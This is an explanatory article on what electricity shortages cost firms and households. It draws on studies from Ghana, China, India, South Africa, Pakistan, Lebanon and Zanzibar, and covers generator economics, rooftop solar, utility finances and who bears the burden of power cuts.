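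The researchers compared garment makers who had power on a given day with others in the same town who didn't. This removes the influence of anything that affected the whole town, such as Easter orders for new clothes. It also leaves out days when everybody lost power, so the study probably understates the total damage.

Each extra blackout day in a week reduced a garment maker's revenue by 5.43 cedis but expenses by only 1.67 cedis, so profit fell by about 3.75 cedis, or 11% of an average week's profit. In a six-day working week, an average day accounts for about 17% of the week's profit, so a blackout day wiped out roughly two-thirds of a day's profit.

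Owners worked about half an hour less on a blackout day and about 11 minutes more on the next day with power, so they made up a little over a third of the lost time. Blackouts also did less harm when another garment maker in the owner's circle still had electricity. The draft describes this as a kind of insurance between neighbours, which works only if the cuts don't hit everyone at once.

The published version, *Lights Off, Lights On* (Hardy and McCasland 2021), however, finds that the large losses fell on people who worked alone. Firms with employees had no measurable loss of output, and their workers put in more hours while the firms paid less in weekly wages. The 2016 draft suggests that this happened because owners shifted work from skilled workers to low-paid apprentices. A firm with spare labor can sew by foot pedal for a day, but an owner who works alone has no one to share the extra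 work.

### Buying parts, changing products

Given months or years, firms can adapt to power shortages. In *Electricity shortages and firm productivity*, Fisher-Vanden, Mansur and Wang (2015) followed 23,000 energy-intensive Chinese firms from 1999 to 2004, when shortages became severe. Because they tracked the same firms over time, they could separate the effect of a poor power supply from other disadvantages of a firm's location. The firms began to buy parts and materials that they used to make themselves. For instance, a manufacturer that had cast its own metal parts might order them from a supplier with a better power connection.

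Outsourcing kept productivity from falling much, but the growing scarcity of electricity raised unit production costs by 8%. A researcher who looked only at productivity would have concluded that the shortages barely affected China's factories. Outsourcing also requires suppliers that still have power. China was large enough to have them, but a small country with one failing grid may not be.

Ghana's smaller manufacturers did worse. Abeberese, Ackah and Asuming (2017) surveyed more than 800 of them about the years 2011 to 2015, which include all of the rationing and a period before it. They compared firms that the rationing programme had exposed to outages to different degrees, assuming that this exposure had little to do with how well each firm was run. The average firm had outages on about ten days a month. Ending them could raise productivity by 10%, according to IGC's research summary,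 *Analysing the extent and sources of productivity losses from electricity shortages*.

That is far more than the 2–3% that the Indian formula would give for a 7% shortage. The cuts in Ghana were worse, and small firms have fewer ways to cope. But the exact figure is somewhat uncertain, because surveys that ask owners to recall several years of business are less reliable than annual accounts.

Generators did not noticeably reduce the damage in Ghana. The published version, *Productivity Losses and Firm Responses to Electricity Shortages*, also examines the cheaper response of making more of the products that need less electricity. A carpenter could sell more hand-finished stools and fewer machine-turned table legs, for example. This keeps the workers busy, though the firm presumably had reasons to prefer its old mix of products.

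Lashitew tested the value of generators on a much larger scale, using surveys of 63,200 manufacturing plants in 121 developing countries from 2006 to 2019. The plants reported almost 14 outages a month on average. To separate the effect of power cuts from that of a badly run city, Lashitew compared industries within the same city. Corrupt officials or bad roads hurt a steelworks and a bakery alike, but power cuts should hurt the steelworks more. The effect of power cuts on sales growth was indeed about five times as large in basic metals as in food and drink.

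Energy-intensive firms with generators suffered about as much as those without. Generators kept their factories open, but sales growth and productivity still fell. Firms without generators lost working hours instead.

This is hard to reconcile with the evidence from India, where plants without generators did much worse. Part of the explanation may be that the firms hurt most by cuts have the strongest reason to buy a generator, so comparing owners with non-owners makes generators look less useful than they are. The small generators that Ghanaian workshops can afford also produce expensive power. Lashitew's method measures how much worse energy-intensive industries do than others, so it leaves out any damage that all industries share. The Indian simulations assume that a plant can keep its machines running on generator power, but generators break down and run out of fuel. The safest reading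 is that a generator protects a large plant's output but raises its costs, and that small firms often can't rely on one even to protect output.

### Firms that never start or never grow

All of these studies survey only existing firms, so they miss some of the losses. A woman who gave up on opening a cold store because of power cuts does not appear in any factory survey, and neither does the second production line that an owner decided not to buy. In Lashitew's sample, 16.9% of plants named electricity as their biggest obstacle, more than named any of the other 15 obstacles listed, including access to finance. That share would presumably be higher if the sample included people who never started a business because of the power supply.

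National growth figures can in principle capture these missing firms. In *Power Outages and Economic Growth in Africa*, Andersen and Dalgaard (2013) compared sub-Saharan countries from 1995 to 2007. Because a booming economy can overload its grid, they used lightning to isolate the effect of outages, since it damages power lines whether or not the economy is doing well. They found that outages slowed growth substantially.

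That finding is weaker evidence than the factory studies because it compares only a few dozen countries, which differ in many ways besides their power supply. Lightning also damages computers, and the same two economists, working with other colleagues, linked it to a slower spread of information technology across American states. Some of the apparent harm from power cuts in Africa could therefore come from lightning damage to electronics. Still, decades of unreliable power probably have some effect on who starts a business.

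### South Africa's missing growth

South African economists disagree about how much damage power cuts do, even though the country has good statistics, a single dominant utility and a published schedule of cuts. The country had 3,776 hours of load-shedding in 2022, more than three times as many as in 2021, according to Polity's *South Africa power outages may have reduced growth by 3.2 percentage points* (2023). By May 2023, that year's total had already passed the total for 2022.

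South Africa's central bank estimated that load-shedding reduced economic growth by 0.7 to 3.2 percentage points, depending on the model, and noted that other institutions' estimates ranged from 0.4 to 4.2 points. Codera's *Comparison of load shedding cost estimates* shows an even higher estimate from the consultancy PwC.

| Who made the estimate | Period | Percentage points taken off growth |
|---|---|---|
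| Reserve Bank, several models | 2022 | 0.7 to 3.2 |
| PwC | 2022 | Up to 5 |
| Nova Economics | Mid-2022 to mid-2023 | 1.15 |
| Reserve Bank, before January 2023 | 2023 | 0.6 |
| Reserve Bank, January 2023 | 2023 | Up to 2 |
| Reserve Bank, later estimate | 2023 | About 1.8 |

Estimates differ partly because forecasters have to guess how many cuts there will be. In February 2023 the National Treasury expected the economy to grow by 0.9% that year, while the Reserve Bank expected 0.3%. BusinessLIVE (2023) reported that the finance minister, Enoch Godongwana, attributed the difference to their views of how bad load-shedding would get, and later acknowledged that estimates of its impact are sensitive to the assumptions behind them.

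Another reason is the value of lost load, the assumed cost to the economy of each kilowatt-hour not supplied. PwC had put it at R50, about $3 at the time. South Africa produces about R7 trillion of goods and services a year and uses roughly 200 billion kilowatt-hours, or about R35 of output per kilowatt-hour. At R50, the damage from losing a kilowatt-hour would exceed the average output per kilowatt-hour used. That is possible for a smelter, where metal hardens in the pot when the power fails, but not for most homes at two in the morning. Daily Maverick (2023) reported that PwC had come to think R50 was probably too high, partly because more of the cuts were falling at night and on weekends.

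Researchers disagree about this value in other countries too. Gonzales and colleagues used card sales after the Chilean blackout to calculate a value of between $1,118 and $2,170 for each megawatt-hour lost, with the lower figure allowing for deferred purchases. A survey for Chile's energy commission put it at about $6,430 for commercial customers in cuts of four hours or more. PwC's R50 works out at about $3,000. The card figures are a minimum because they leave out lost factory production and inconvenience, while the survey figures may be too high because respondents lose nothing by exaggerating.

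PwC's estimate that load-shedding took five percentage points off growth in 2022 is also implausible. It implies that the economy would otherwise have grown by nearly 7%, a rate South Africa has not reached in decades. Codera, a South African analytics firm, points out that this is more than six points above what the Reserve Bank or the International Monetary Fund thought the country could achieve.

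Large published totals also need careful reading. According to Codera, Nova Economics estimated that power rationing cost South Africa almost R225 billion from the start of 2020 to early 2023, and described this as a cumulative 15 percentage points of growth. R225 billion is only about 1% of what the country produced over those 13 quarters, not 15%, so the 15 points presumably come from adding up quarterly effects at annual rates.

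A cut in output also differs from a cut in growth. Suppose an economy would produce 100 every year, but load-shedding reduces that to 98. Growth is −2% in the first year. In the second year output is 98 again and growth is zero, although the power cuts are just as bad. When they end, output returns to 100 and growth rises to about 2% for one year. Growth figures therefore change when power cuts get worse or better, but reveal little about a shortage that stays the same.

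South Africa's economy grew by 0.7% in 2023 despite a record year of power cuts, closer to the Treasury's forecast than to the Reserve Bank's. In *Recent GDP growth outcomes exceed expectations despite record power outages*, Khoza, Tshenkeng and colleagues at the Reserve Bank attribute the better-than-expected first half of that year to firms having adapted to load-shedding. Mining, manufacturing and finance all did better than forecast. Eskom had also postponed planned maintenance and burned more fuel in its emergency turbines, which kept more power available but left it with costs to pay later.

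Eskom suspended load-shedding on 26 March 2024, did not resume it for ten months, and imposed only a few short spells in the first half of 2025. Statistics South Africa reported growth of 0.6% for 2024, slightly less than the year before, and growth was still only around 1% in 2025. Growth should have jumped if the Reserve Bank's estimate that load-shedding took about 1.8 percentage points off growth in 2023 was right and the loss was fully reversible.

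The first quarter of 2024 still had plenty of power cuts, a drought hurt farming, and the country's railways and ports were in poor shape, all of which held back the recovery. The weak recovery therefore does not prove that load-shedding was harmless, but it makes the highest estimates very hard to believe, since the end of a five-point drag should have been visible even in a bad year.

By 2023, much of the damage may have shifted from lost output to money spent on workarounds and factories never built. Firms that had bought solar panels or moved their shifts gained little output when the grid recovered, because they had already found a way to produce, but they did not get back the money they had spent. The factories that nobody had built during 15 years of cuts were still missing in April 2024.

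## What backup power do people buy, and what does it do to the grid?

For decades, firms facing power cuts mostly bought diesel generators. Oseni and Pollitt, in *A Firm Level Analysis of Outage Loss Differentials and Self-Generation*, studied 2,665 firms in eight African countries that lost sales to power cuts in 2007. In Nigeria, 86% of these firms owned a generator, compared with 28% in South Africa and 12% in Zambia. More recently, solar panels and batteries have become cheap enough for many businesses and better-off households. Unlike diesel generators, which stand idle when the grid is working, solar panels keep replacing grid power after the cuts end, so they also change the grid's finances.

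### When a generator pays for itself

A generator costs money even if it never runs, because the owner pays interest and maintenance while it loses value. Each hour of use adds fuel but avoids the loss that an hour without power would cause. A simple formula gives the hours of cuts a year at which buying one breaks even:

break-even hours = yearly cost of owning it ÷ (loss avoided per hour − fuel cost per hour)

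The furniture workshop in the previous section lost six hours a week, or about 300 hours a year. Suppose its machines draw 10 kilowatts. Prices vary between countries, but a diesel generator of that size might cost $6,000. Owning it would then cost $1,800 a year, made up of $900 in interest at 15%, $600 for wear (a tenth of the price) and $300 for maintenance. It burns about 3.5 litres of diesel an hour, which costs $4.20 at $1.20 a litre.

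| What the workshop would do without a generator | Profit lost per hour of cuts | Break-even hours a year | Yearly gain from buying a generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff stand idle and make up nothing | $40.00 | 50 | $8,940 |
| Staff make up four hours in six on overtime | $33.33 | 62 | $6,940 |
| Staff know the schedule and make up four hours at normal pay | $6.67 | 730 | −$1,060 |

In the first case, the value of lost load is $4 per kilowatt-hour, and the generator pays for itself with an hour of cuts a week. In the last case, the generator is a waste of money. A utility that publishes a schedule and keeps to it can therefore save some customers from buying a generator. Oseni and Pollitt cite a study of Cameroonian industry that found advance notice could reduce the cost of interruptions by 20–33%.

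Power from the workshop's generator costs about $1.02 per kilowatt-hour because the $1,800 is spread over only 300 hours. With 1,000 hours of cuts, it would cost 60 cents. *When do firms generate?* (Steinbuks and Foster, 2010), a study of 8,483 firms in 25 countries, found that self-generation in Africa costs about three times the subsidised grid price on average.

Large firms pay less per unit of backup electricity. A generator ten times as powerful costs much less than ten times the price, partly because it still needs only one control panel and one visit from the mechanic. Big engines also waste less fuel. A small workshop has to buy a generator powerful enough to start its largest motor, then run it well below capacity, which burns more fuel per unit of electricity. Small firms also usually pay more to borrow. At 30% interest, the workshop's generator would cost $2,700 a year to own instead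 of $1,800.

Energy for Growth Hub suggests that neighbouring firms share a generator to get some of these savings. They would have to agree on who pays for the fuel and who switches off first when the generator can't supply everyone.

A firm's size affects whether it buys a generator at least as much as power cuts do. Steinbuks and Foster estimate that about 20% of firms would own one even if the grid never failed, for reasons such as emergencies or export rules. Oseni and Pollitt found that, within a country, firms with more employees were more likely to own one, while the number of outage days made almost no difference.

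### Why owners still lose heavily

Steinbuks and Foster report that firms with generators valued lost power at less than $50 an hour, compared with more than $150 for firms without. But they found that the benefits of owning a generator did not significantly exceed the costs.

Oseni and Pollitt object that this approach treats the cost of running the generator as the owner's whole loss. Owners can lose more than that, because a generator may be too small to run everything and machines may need restarting after each cut. Oseni and Pollitt used the losses that firms reported, then estimated what generator owners would have lost without a generator and what firms without generators would have lost with one.

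| Loss per kilowatt-hour not supplied, 2007 | Owners | Owners, if they had no generator | Non-owners | Non-owners, if they had a generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghana | $2.89 | $3.32 | $1.54 | $1.45 |
| Nigeria | $2.01 | $2.15 | $1.78 | $1.66 |
| Kenya | $20.29 | $22.33 | $28.89 | $24.28 |
| Senegal | $6.70 | $18.96 | $25.06 | $13.54 |
| South Africa | $4.40 | $4.45 | $9.30 | $6.00 |

Ghanaian firms with generators lost almost twice as much per unit as firms without them. As in Lashitew's surveys, this is probably because the firms hurt most by cuts are the ones that buy generators. If a plastics factory would lose $1,000 an hour without a generator, and its generator keeps 60% of the work going, it still loses $400 an hour, while a tailor with no generator might lose $20.

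The estimated savings from generators vary widely. Without them, owners would have lost 183% more in Senegal but only 1% more in South Africa. In Nigeria, generators saved their owners 14 cents for each kilowatt-hour that the grid failed to deliver. Grid power cost 7 cents per kilowatt-hour there, so if generator power cost three times as much, the saving would only just cover the extra 14 cents.

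The true savings from generators are probably larger than these estimates, at least in Nigeria, where it is hard to believe that 86% of those firms bought a machine that barely paid for its fuel. The estimates allow for a firm's size, industry and electricity use, but they can't fully account for how badly it needs power at a particular moment. The data also didn't include how large the generators were or how much their owners ran them.

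### The machines that firms don't buy

Even a generator that pays for itself uses money that could have bought something more productive. If power were reliable, the workshop could have spent its $6,000 on a better saw and made more furniture. With 300 hours of cuts a year, the generator may well be the better purchase, but it only restores the output the workshop would have had on a good grid, and it leaves the workshop $6,000 less to invest.

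In *How inadequate provision of public infrastructure and services affects private investment*, Reinikka and Svensson (1999) found that an unreliable power supply significantly reduced productive investment by firms in Uganda. Firms could compensate by investing in their own supply, but they then installed less productive equipment. Reinikka and Svensson concluded that economic reforms would do little for private investment unless public services also improved.

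That conclusion rests on evidence from one country in the 1990s, and firms with a poor power supply may have had other reasons to invest less. But the mechanism is simple, and it should be strongest where firms can't borrow, because a firm with plenty of credit can buy both the generator and the saw.

The same lack of credit keeps many firms on diesel. Solar panels need no fuel, but in Nigeria they cost perhaps 20 times as much up front as a generator, according to the Works in Progress article *Every generator is a policy failure*. The article also casts doubt on whether today's battery packs can reliably run a business with ovens and machines.

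### South Africa's solar boom

More South African firms and households could afford the up-front cost, and the severe power cuts of 2022 and 2023 gave them a reason to pay it. Privately owned rooftop solar capacity rose from roughly 2,000 megawatts in July 2022 to 8,294 in May 2026, according to grid company estimates in MyBroadband's *South Africans with solar power give Eskom a kick in the teeth*. It grew by 30.6% in the last year of that period.

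Most of South Africa's rooftop solar panels are on shopping malls, warehouses, farms and other commercial properties, according to Engineering News' *Capacity of rooftop solar installed in South Africa has passed 8 GW*. About 675,000 households had panels in 2025, 86% more than three years earlier. Over two-thirds of these households were in Gauteng and the Western Cape, two of the country's richest provinces.

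IEA PVPS's *South Africa* describes how the government helped by dropping licensing requirements and offering tax breaks. Households could claim back 25% of the price of new panels, up to R15,000, if they began using them between March 2023 and February 2024. The rebate did not cover the batteries and inverters that keep the lights on during a cut. Ordinary grid-connected panels switch off when the grid fails, to protect people repairing the lines, so the rebate mainly rewarded households for buying less electricity from Eskom.

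For two years, South African businesses could deduct 125% of the cost of a new solar system from their taxable income. At the 27% company tax rate, a R1 million system cut the tax bill by R337,500. But small systems already qualified for a 100% deduction, so for them the incentive added only R67,500.

Demand for solar fell when South Africa's power cuts stopped. Kenning's *South Africa's rooftop solar has helped alleviate load shedding* reports a steep decline in the market for home systems. The country added 2.4 gigawatts of solar in 2023, 1.1 in 2024 and 1.6 in 2025, according to Global Solar Council figures in Whitley's *How System Integrators and Installers Grow SA's Market* (2026). An industry forecast in pv magazine's *South Africa adds 1.6 GW of solar in 2025* (2026) still listed the lack of power cuts as a risk to household sales, along with a shortage of grid connections. The market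 kept growing largely because Eskom's price rises had made solar power cheaper than grid power, according to Engineering News.

Nobody knows exactly how much rooftop solar South Africa has. *Missed opportunity* (Creamer, 2026) reports that the country's Public Affairs Research Institute (PARI) used satellite and aerial photographs and found 3,495 megawatts, less than half the grid company's figure. Old photographs could explain some of the gap, but even at 30% growth a year, the photographs would have to be about three years old to explain all of it. *New rules for rooftop solar in South Africa gazetted* (van Rooyen, 2026) reports that rules published in December 2026 require owners to register all grid-connected systems of up to 100 kilowatts, including older ones. Registration may produce better data.

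### Pakistan's faster boom

The price of grid electricity in Pakistan more than doubled between 2021 and 2024, while a glut in China made solar panels very cheap. Pakistan imported about 17 gigawatts of panels in 2024, roughly twice as much as the year before, and imports stayed high in 2025. Its national grid has never delivered more than about 30 gigawatts at once. Factories, shops and households bought panels, as did farmers who had been running irrigation pumps on diesel or grid power.

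Few of these buyers appear in the utilities' records. At the end of 2024, only about 4 gigawatts of solar capacity belonged to customers with net metering, an arrangement that credits owners for the surplus power they send to the grid. Others put panels on their roofs and bought less electricity. Pakistanis also began importing lithium batteries in large numbers, which let them use solar power in the evening instead of buying from the grid.

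### When the best customers leave

A grid has many costs that don't shrink when customers use less, such as wires, transformers and loans for power stations. Imagine a utility that sells 100 million kilowatt-hours a year. It has $8 million of fixed costs and spends another 4 cents on fuel for each kilowatt-hour, so it must charge 12 cents to break even. If solar panels replace 10% of its sales, it saves the fuel but has to recover the same $8 million from the remaining sales. The price rises to 12.9 cents, which makes panels attractive to more customers.

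People in the industry call this a "death spiral", but the losses can level off. Fixed costs make up two-thirds of this utility's total, so each 1% of sales it loses raises the price by about 0.67%. If a 1% price rise cuts sales by 0.5%, the first 1% loss leads to another 0.33%, then 0.11%, and the total levels off at 1.5%. The losses keep growing only if a 1% price rise cuts sales by at least 1.5%. Cheap batteries could bring customers' response to price rises closer to that threshold.

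The first customers to leave are usually well off, because they can pay for the panels. Losing them makes the problem worse where the utility charges them extra to subsidise poorer customers, as many South African municipalities do.

### Is it happening in South Africa?

Many South Africans buy electricity from their municipality, which resells power from Eskom. Mail & Guardian reports that municipalities are losing revenue as businesses and wealthier households turn to solar, while the cost of maintaining the networks stays the same. Electricity sales also help pay for other public services. Prices are still rising, by an average of 8.76% for Eskom's direct customers in April 2026, according to Press Portal's *South Africa Tops 300 Days Without Loadshedding as Private Solar Adds 5,000MW* (2026).

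This fits the spiral, but it doesn't show that solar caused the price rises. Eskom's prices rose several-fold between 2007 and 2022, before rooftop solar was widespread, largely because of expensive new power stations and debt. High prices clearly encouraged people to buy panels, but the evidence that panels then raised prices is weaker. Municipalities also lose a lot of money to theft and unpaid bills, and PARI (2026) argues that years of low spending on maintenance have weakened their finances.

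Municipalities may also be less exposed than Eskom to lost sales, because they can buy less electricity when they sell less. Purchases from Eskom make up more than 85% of their electricity costs, according to SolarQuarter's *South Africa's Rooftop Solar And Battery Storage Could Save Municipalities Billions* (2026). With only 15% of costs fixed, a municipality that lost 10% of its sales would have to raise prices by just 1.7% to cover its costs. It would still lose its profit on those sales, but Eskom would have the larger problem because it would still have to pay for its power stations.

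Gaylor Montmasson-Clair, an economist at the research organisation TIPS, told 1619 Education that fears about municipal revenue were overblown. He argued that municipalities could benefit by buying their customers' surplus solar power. PARI's figures suggest there is plenty to buy. Creamer reports that about 30% of potential rooftop output goes to waste and that only 52 municipalities let customers feed surplus power into the grid.

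A municipality can make money by buying surplus rooftop solar power from its customers for less than it pays Eskom. But the surplus comes around midday, when power is worth least. In *Rooftop solar could save municipalities billions on bulk electricity purchases*, Creamer (2026) reports that municipalities could save much more by leasing batteries to store this surplus until the evening.

Another response is to charge customers more for being connected and less for each unit they use. Eskom has raised its fixed fee by nearly 29%, according to the *Light Paper* (2026) from GoSolr, which supplies home solar systems and so has an interest in the matter. GoSolr complains that using less electricity no longer guarantees meaningful savings, but the fee is meant to have that effect. Solar owners still rely on the grid at night and in bad weather, and a fixed fee makes them pay for that. If the fee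 rises too far, though, some will buy a bigger battery and disconnect completely.

### Is it happening in Pakistan?

Pakistan is a better example of the spiral. Its government signed contracts that oblige it to pay many power stations whether or not they run, and those payments make up more than half the cost of the power its utilities buy. So when a factory switches to solar, the utilities save little. The government calculated that customers with net metering had shifted 159 billion rupees of costs onto everyone else by the end of 2024. It published that figure while arguing for lower payments to solar owners, so it had a reason to make the number look large.

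But in April 2025 the government cut household electricity prices by about 7.4 rupees a unit, helped by renegotiated contracts with power stations and money from a fuel levy. This moved some of the cost to taxpayers and motorists, but it interrupted the price spiral. In early 2026 the electricity regulator also moved to cut sharply what new solar owners are paid for their surplus power. That protects the utilities' revenue in the short run, but it also gives owners a reason to store the power in a battery and buy even less from the grid.

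### Does private backup help end the cuts?

Solar panels leave more grid power for everyone else, because they reduce their owners' demand every sunny day. A diesel generator that runs only during cuts doesn't, because its owner uses as much grid power as before whenever the grid is on. A battery without panels can even make a shortage worse, since it draws extra power to recharge when the electricity returns and loses some of it in storage.

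Private solar panels helped substantially in South Africa. PARI's figures imply that each kilowatt of panels produces about 1,700 kilowatt-hours a year. At that rate, the 6,000 megawatts added since July 2022 could produce around 10 billion kilowatt-hours a year. If the 3,776 hours of load-shedding in 2022 averaged stage 3, or 3,000 megawatts, Eskom cut off about 11 billion kilowatt-hours that year. So the panels private buyers installed in four years may produce nearly as much electricity as Eskom cut off in 2022, although their output is much lower if PARI's count of the panels is right. Large public projects contributed little at first. TechCentral reports, citing the CSIR, a state research council, that Eskom and independent renewable producers added no new capacity in 2024.

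South Africa's electricity demand peaks on winter evenings, when solar panels produce nothing. Solar still helps meet that peak, because operators can save diesel and the water in pumped-storage dams during the day and use them after dark.

Eskom's repairs to its power stations probably contributed more than the new panels. The stations were available about 55% of the time in 2023 and about 65% more recently. Ten extra percentage points on a fleet of around 45,000 megawatts provide about 39 billion kilowatt-hours a year, almost four times the estimate for the new panels, and much of it is available in the evening. But availability was also about 65% in 2020, when Eskom still had to cut people off. *NTCSA estimates that rooftop solar PV reached 8,294MW in May 2026* quotes an analysis that therefore calls the fall in demand "a pivotal factor". Solar explains only part of that fall, because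 high prices and a weak economy also reduced demand.

Solar frees up power for other customers but also reduces utilities' sales, and the balance between these effects depends on whether the grid is short of power. In 2023, each new panel in South Africa freed up electricity that Eskom could send to somebody else. By early 2026, the country had gone more than 300 days without load-shedding, so a new panel mostly reduced Eskom's sales. When Pakistan's solar boom began, the country already had more power stations than it could afford to run. Many of its remaining cuts were in areas where utilities lost money to theft and unpaid bills, so more solar on the roofs of paying customers elsewhere did little to end them.

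## Who bears the cost of power cuts?

Pakistan's remaining power cuts are concentrated in areas where many people steal electricity or don't pay their bills. These areas tend to be poor, so the cuts fall mostly on people with little money. Losing power more often than others is one of three kinds of inequality. The other two are that some people can replace lost power while their neighbours can't, and that the same hour without power harms some people more. The people worst off in one way aren't always worst off in the others.

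### Some neighbourhoods lose power more often

In spring 2015 the official schedule in Accra, Ghana's capital, gave every neighbourhood 24 hours of power followed by 12 hours without. Volunteers in 32 neighbourhoods texted a civil society project, The Dumsor Report, whenever their power went off or came back. Two weeks of usable messages show that the utility did not keep to the schedule. On days scheduled to have 12 hours of power, the poorest fifth of neighbourhoods, ranked by housing quality, got about 7.5 hours and the richest fifth got about 17.5.

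The utility was short of cash, and richer customers use more electricity, pay higher rates and settle their bills faster. Charles Wereko-Brobby, who used to run Ghana's Volta River Authority, said the only schedule that mattered was based on where the utility expected to get paid. Politicians and senior utility staff also tend to live in rich neighbourhoods. The wires there may be newer, in which case some of the gap between rich and poor areas comes from faults rather than anyone's decision.

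Two weeks of messages from one city is limited evidence, but a survey of 36 African countries by Afrobarometer, a polling network, supports the same conclusion. Among about 31,000 people with a grid connection, those who more often went without food, clean water, medicine, cooking fuel or cash also had electricity less of the time. The gap is smaller, but still present, between people in the same district. Some respondents may have lacked electricity because they had run out of money for it, not because of power cuts.

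Cape Town openly protects some of its residents from power cuts. The city owns a pumped-storage plant that pumps water uphill when demand is low and releases it to generate power during national shortages, so the city can often impose a lower stage of load-shedding than Eskom does elsewhere. From 2014 to October 2023, the city's customers lost about 1,955 hours of power, compared with 2,576 for a typical household nationally, according to *Surviving in the dark* (Budlender, 2024). But Eskom directly supplies roughly half of Cape Town's residents, who don't get this protection. The city's own network supplies 81% of white residents and 27% of black African residents.

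That boundary follows the city's existing infrastructure, a plant from 1979 and a network that Budlender presumes also predates the end of apartheid. The city did not draw it to decide who should have power during a shortage. Other exemptions depend on need or bargaining power. The South African government began exempting large state hospitals in 2022, and Eskom pays large industrial customers to reduce demand when instructed, but households in the rotating schedule get no such payment.

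### Lebanon's neighbourhood generators

In Lebanon, how badly power cuts affected a household used to depend heavily on where it was. Until 2021 the state utility supplied between 12 and 21 hours of electricity a day, with the longest cuts far from Beirut. By the following winter the median household got two hours a day and supply was about equally bad everywhere, so what people could buy privately mattered much more than where they lived.

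Most households buy from a neighbourhood generator. The operator runs a large diesel machine, strings cables to nearby buildings and sells each home a limited current. A small subscription of 5 amperes provides about 1,100 watts, enough for lights and a fridge but not for a water heater. Subscribers also face rationing. Human Rights Watch (2020) reported that in the summer of 2020 some operators restricted supply so much that families had to choose between running the fridge and the washing machine. Others switched off for several hours, usually at night.

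Human Rights Watch's *Cut Off From Life Itself* describes a survey of 1,209 households between November 2021 and January 2022, after the currency had collapsed.

| | Poorest fifth of households | Richest fifth |
|---|---|---|
| No access to a generator | 1 in 5 | 1 in 50 |
| Generator bills as a share of income, for those with access | 88% | 21% |
| Hours a day without power from any source | 11 | 6 |
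| Had at least one blackout of 24 hours or more | About half | About a quarter |

Four out of five of the poorest households had access to a generator, but they gave up other things to pay for it. Nearly nine in ten households across all incomes said electricity costs affected their ability to pay for other essentials. The 88% share of income is an average, and families with almost no income probably push it up, since they may be paying from savings or with money from relatives abroad. On the other hand, the survey left out refugee camps, where many of the poorest people in Lebanon live.

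Khodr Al Hawshi, a man in his seventies without a subscription, told Human Rights Watch that he had no running water and cooked only a little at a time because he couldn't keep food cold. He got some light in the evenings from neighbours who could pay for a subscription.

The generator business is worth around $3 billion, and its customers would need it much less if the state grid worked. Human Rights Watch argues that this helps explain why reform keeps failing, because the owners of diesel importers overlap with the political establishment. An adviser to the energy minister admitted on television that the ruin of the electricity sector was related to "the big interests in the generator sector". Exhaust from the generators reaches everyone on the street, including people who can't afford a subscription.

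### Equal cuts, unequal darkness

South Africa's schedules spread power cuts far more evenly than Accra's. *The Inequitable Impact of Equal Rationing* (Mosillo, 2025) matched the schedules with nightly satellite images of 7,274 urban areas between 2016 and 2023. Rich and poor areas lost power for the same number of hours, at similar times of day. But during a cut, brightness fell by 35% in the richest areas and by a further 27% in areas where half the population had low incomes.

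Generators seem to explain at least part of the gap. The gap narrowed when diesel became more expensive, as it would if richer areas were running their generators less. In a survey of Gauteng, the province that includes Johannesburg, 23% of people in the least poor neighbourhoods had solar panels or a generator, compared with 3% in poor ones. A small solar power system costs more than the median person earns in a year.

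The satellite passes between midnight and 2 a.m., when most people are asleep, so it probably picks up security lights and businesses more than lights in kitchens and over desks. Mosillo's result therefore shows that richer areas replace more of the light they lose, but not how much less their residents suffer.

Poor households also benefit less from the published schedule. Some have irregular connections, or share one with a neighbour, and can't tell which block they belong to, so a scheduled cut may surprise them. The furniture workshop's accounts showed that warning is worth a lot.

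### What an hour without power does

Power cuts do the most harm to people who depend on electricity for their wages or their health, and these people are not always poor. Access to backup power does not fully explain why some people suffer more than others.

In May 2008 the undersea cable to the Tanzanian island of Zanzibar broke, leaving the island without grid power for four weeks, according to the World Bank's *What happens when the power goes out?* The break was unrelated to the state of the local economy, which makes it unusually good evidence of how a power cut affects people. For *Impact of Transitory Income on Birth Weights*, Burlando surveyed 350 households and found that people whose jobs depended on electricity worked 25% less on average, while everyone else worked as much as before. A farmer with no electrical equipment could lose nothing, even though he might be poorer than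 a hotel worker who lost a week's pay.

In *Transitory shocks and birth weights* (2014), Burlando then examined more than 20,000 birth records from a maternity ward and found that babies exposed to the blackout in the womb weighed less and were more likely to have a low birth weight. Women too early in pregnancy to know they were pregnant were about 11% more likely to have an underweight baby, while women who already knew had babies of normal weight. Families that knew may have made sure the mother ate properly. Food prices had not risen, so the most likely cause of the lower weights is lost income, though a month without power can also interrupt water supplies and medical care.

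More teenagers and first-time mothers also became pregnant during the blackout, and their babies tend to be smaller. That could explain some of the drop in weight among babies conceived during the blackout, but not among those conceived before it. Low birth weight is associated with less schooling and more chronic illness later in life, so the effects of four weeks of lost wages may last for decades.

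In *Does the Quality of Electricity Matter?*, Chakravorty, Pelli and Ural Marchand (2013) followed 9,791 households in rural India from 1994 to 2005. They estimate that the spread of grid connections raised non-farm incomes by about 9%, and that connections together with longer, steadier supply raised them by 28.6%. Richer places get better electricity anyway, so to isolate the effect of electricity, the researchers used differences in how fast high-voltage lines spread through each district, combined with the supply each household had in 1994.

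The study's estimate of a 28.6% income gain is probably too high. The study scores each household's supply as 0 for no connection, 0.5 for a poor supply and 1 for a good one. It estimates that moving from 0 to 1 raises income by about 89%, and the average score rose by 0.32 over the period, which gives 28.6%. A simple comparison of households puts the effect of the same move at about 8%, which would make the gain only about 2.6%. The definition of a good supply also changed, from continuous power in 1994 to at least 18 hours a day in 2005, so some of the measured improvement comes from the looser definition. And households that already had power in 1994 were probably better placed to benefit from whatever else the new lines brought. The study supports the view that rural families gain from reliable power, but it does not establish how much.

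### Deaths, clinics and homework

Because Cape Town was partly protected from load-shedding, Budlender could estimate how many deaths the cuts cause. He compared the city with a weighted mix of other South African districts whose death rates had moved like Cape Town's, and checked whether the rates diverged when the city began reducing its cuts. He estimates that each hour of load-shedding avoided prevented about 16 deaths among people aged 65 and over, with a range of 3 to 29. The total for 2014 to 2019 is 547 deaths prevented, with a range of 94 to 1,002. When Cape Town had the same cuts as everywhere else, including a period when the plant was down for maintenance, its death rate was no lower than that of the comparison districts.

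Taken literally, the central estimate implies that load-shedding accounted for 7% of all deaths among older people in Cape Town in the years it occurred. Budlender finds that improbably large and notes that the data are consistent with as little as 1%. Some of those who died may also have had only weeks to live. The evidence that load-shedding increased deaths is much more convincing than the estimate of how many it caused.

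Cape Town's protected areas are richer and whiter than the rest of the city, but their residents are also older on average. Nearly three-quarters of Capetonians aged 65 and over live there, so the policy covers most of the people at greatest risk of dying from a power cut, even though it leaves out most of the city's poor.

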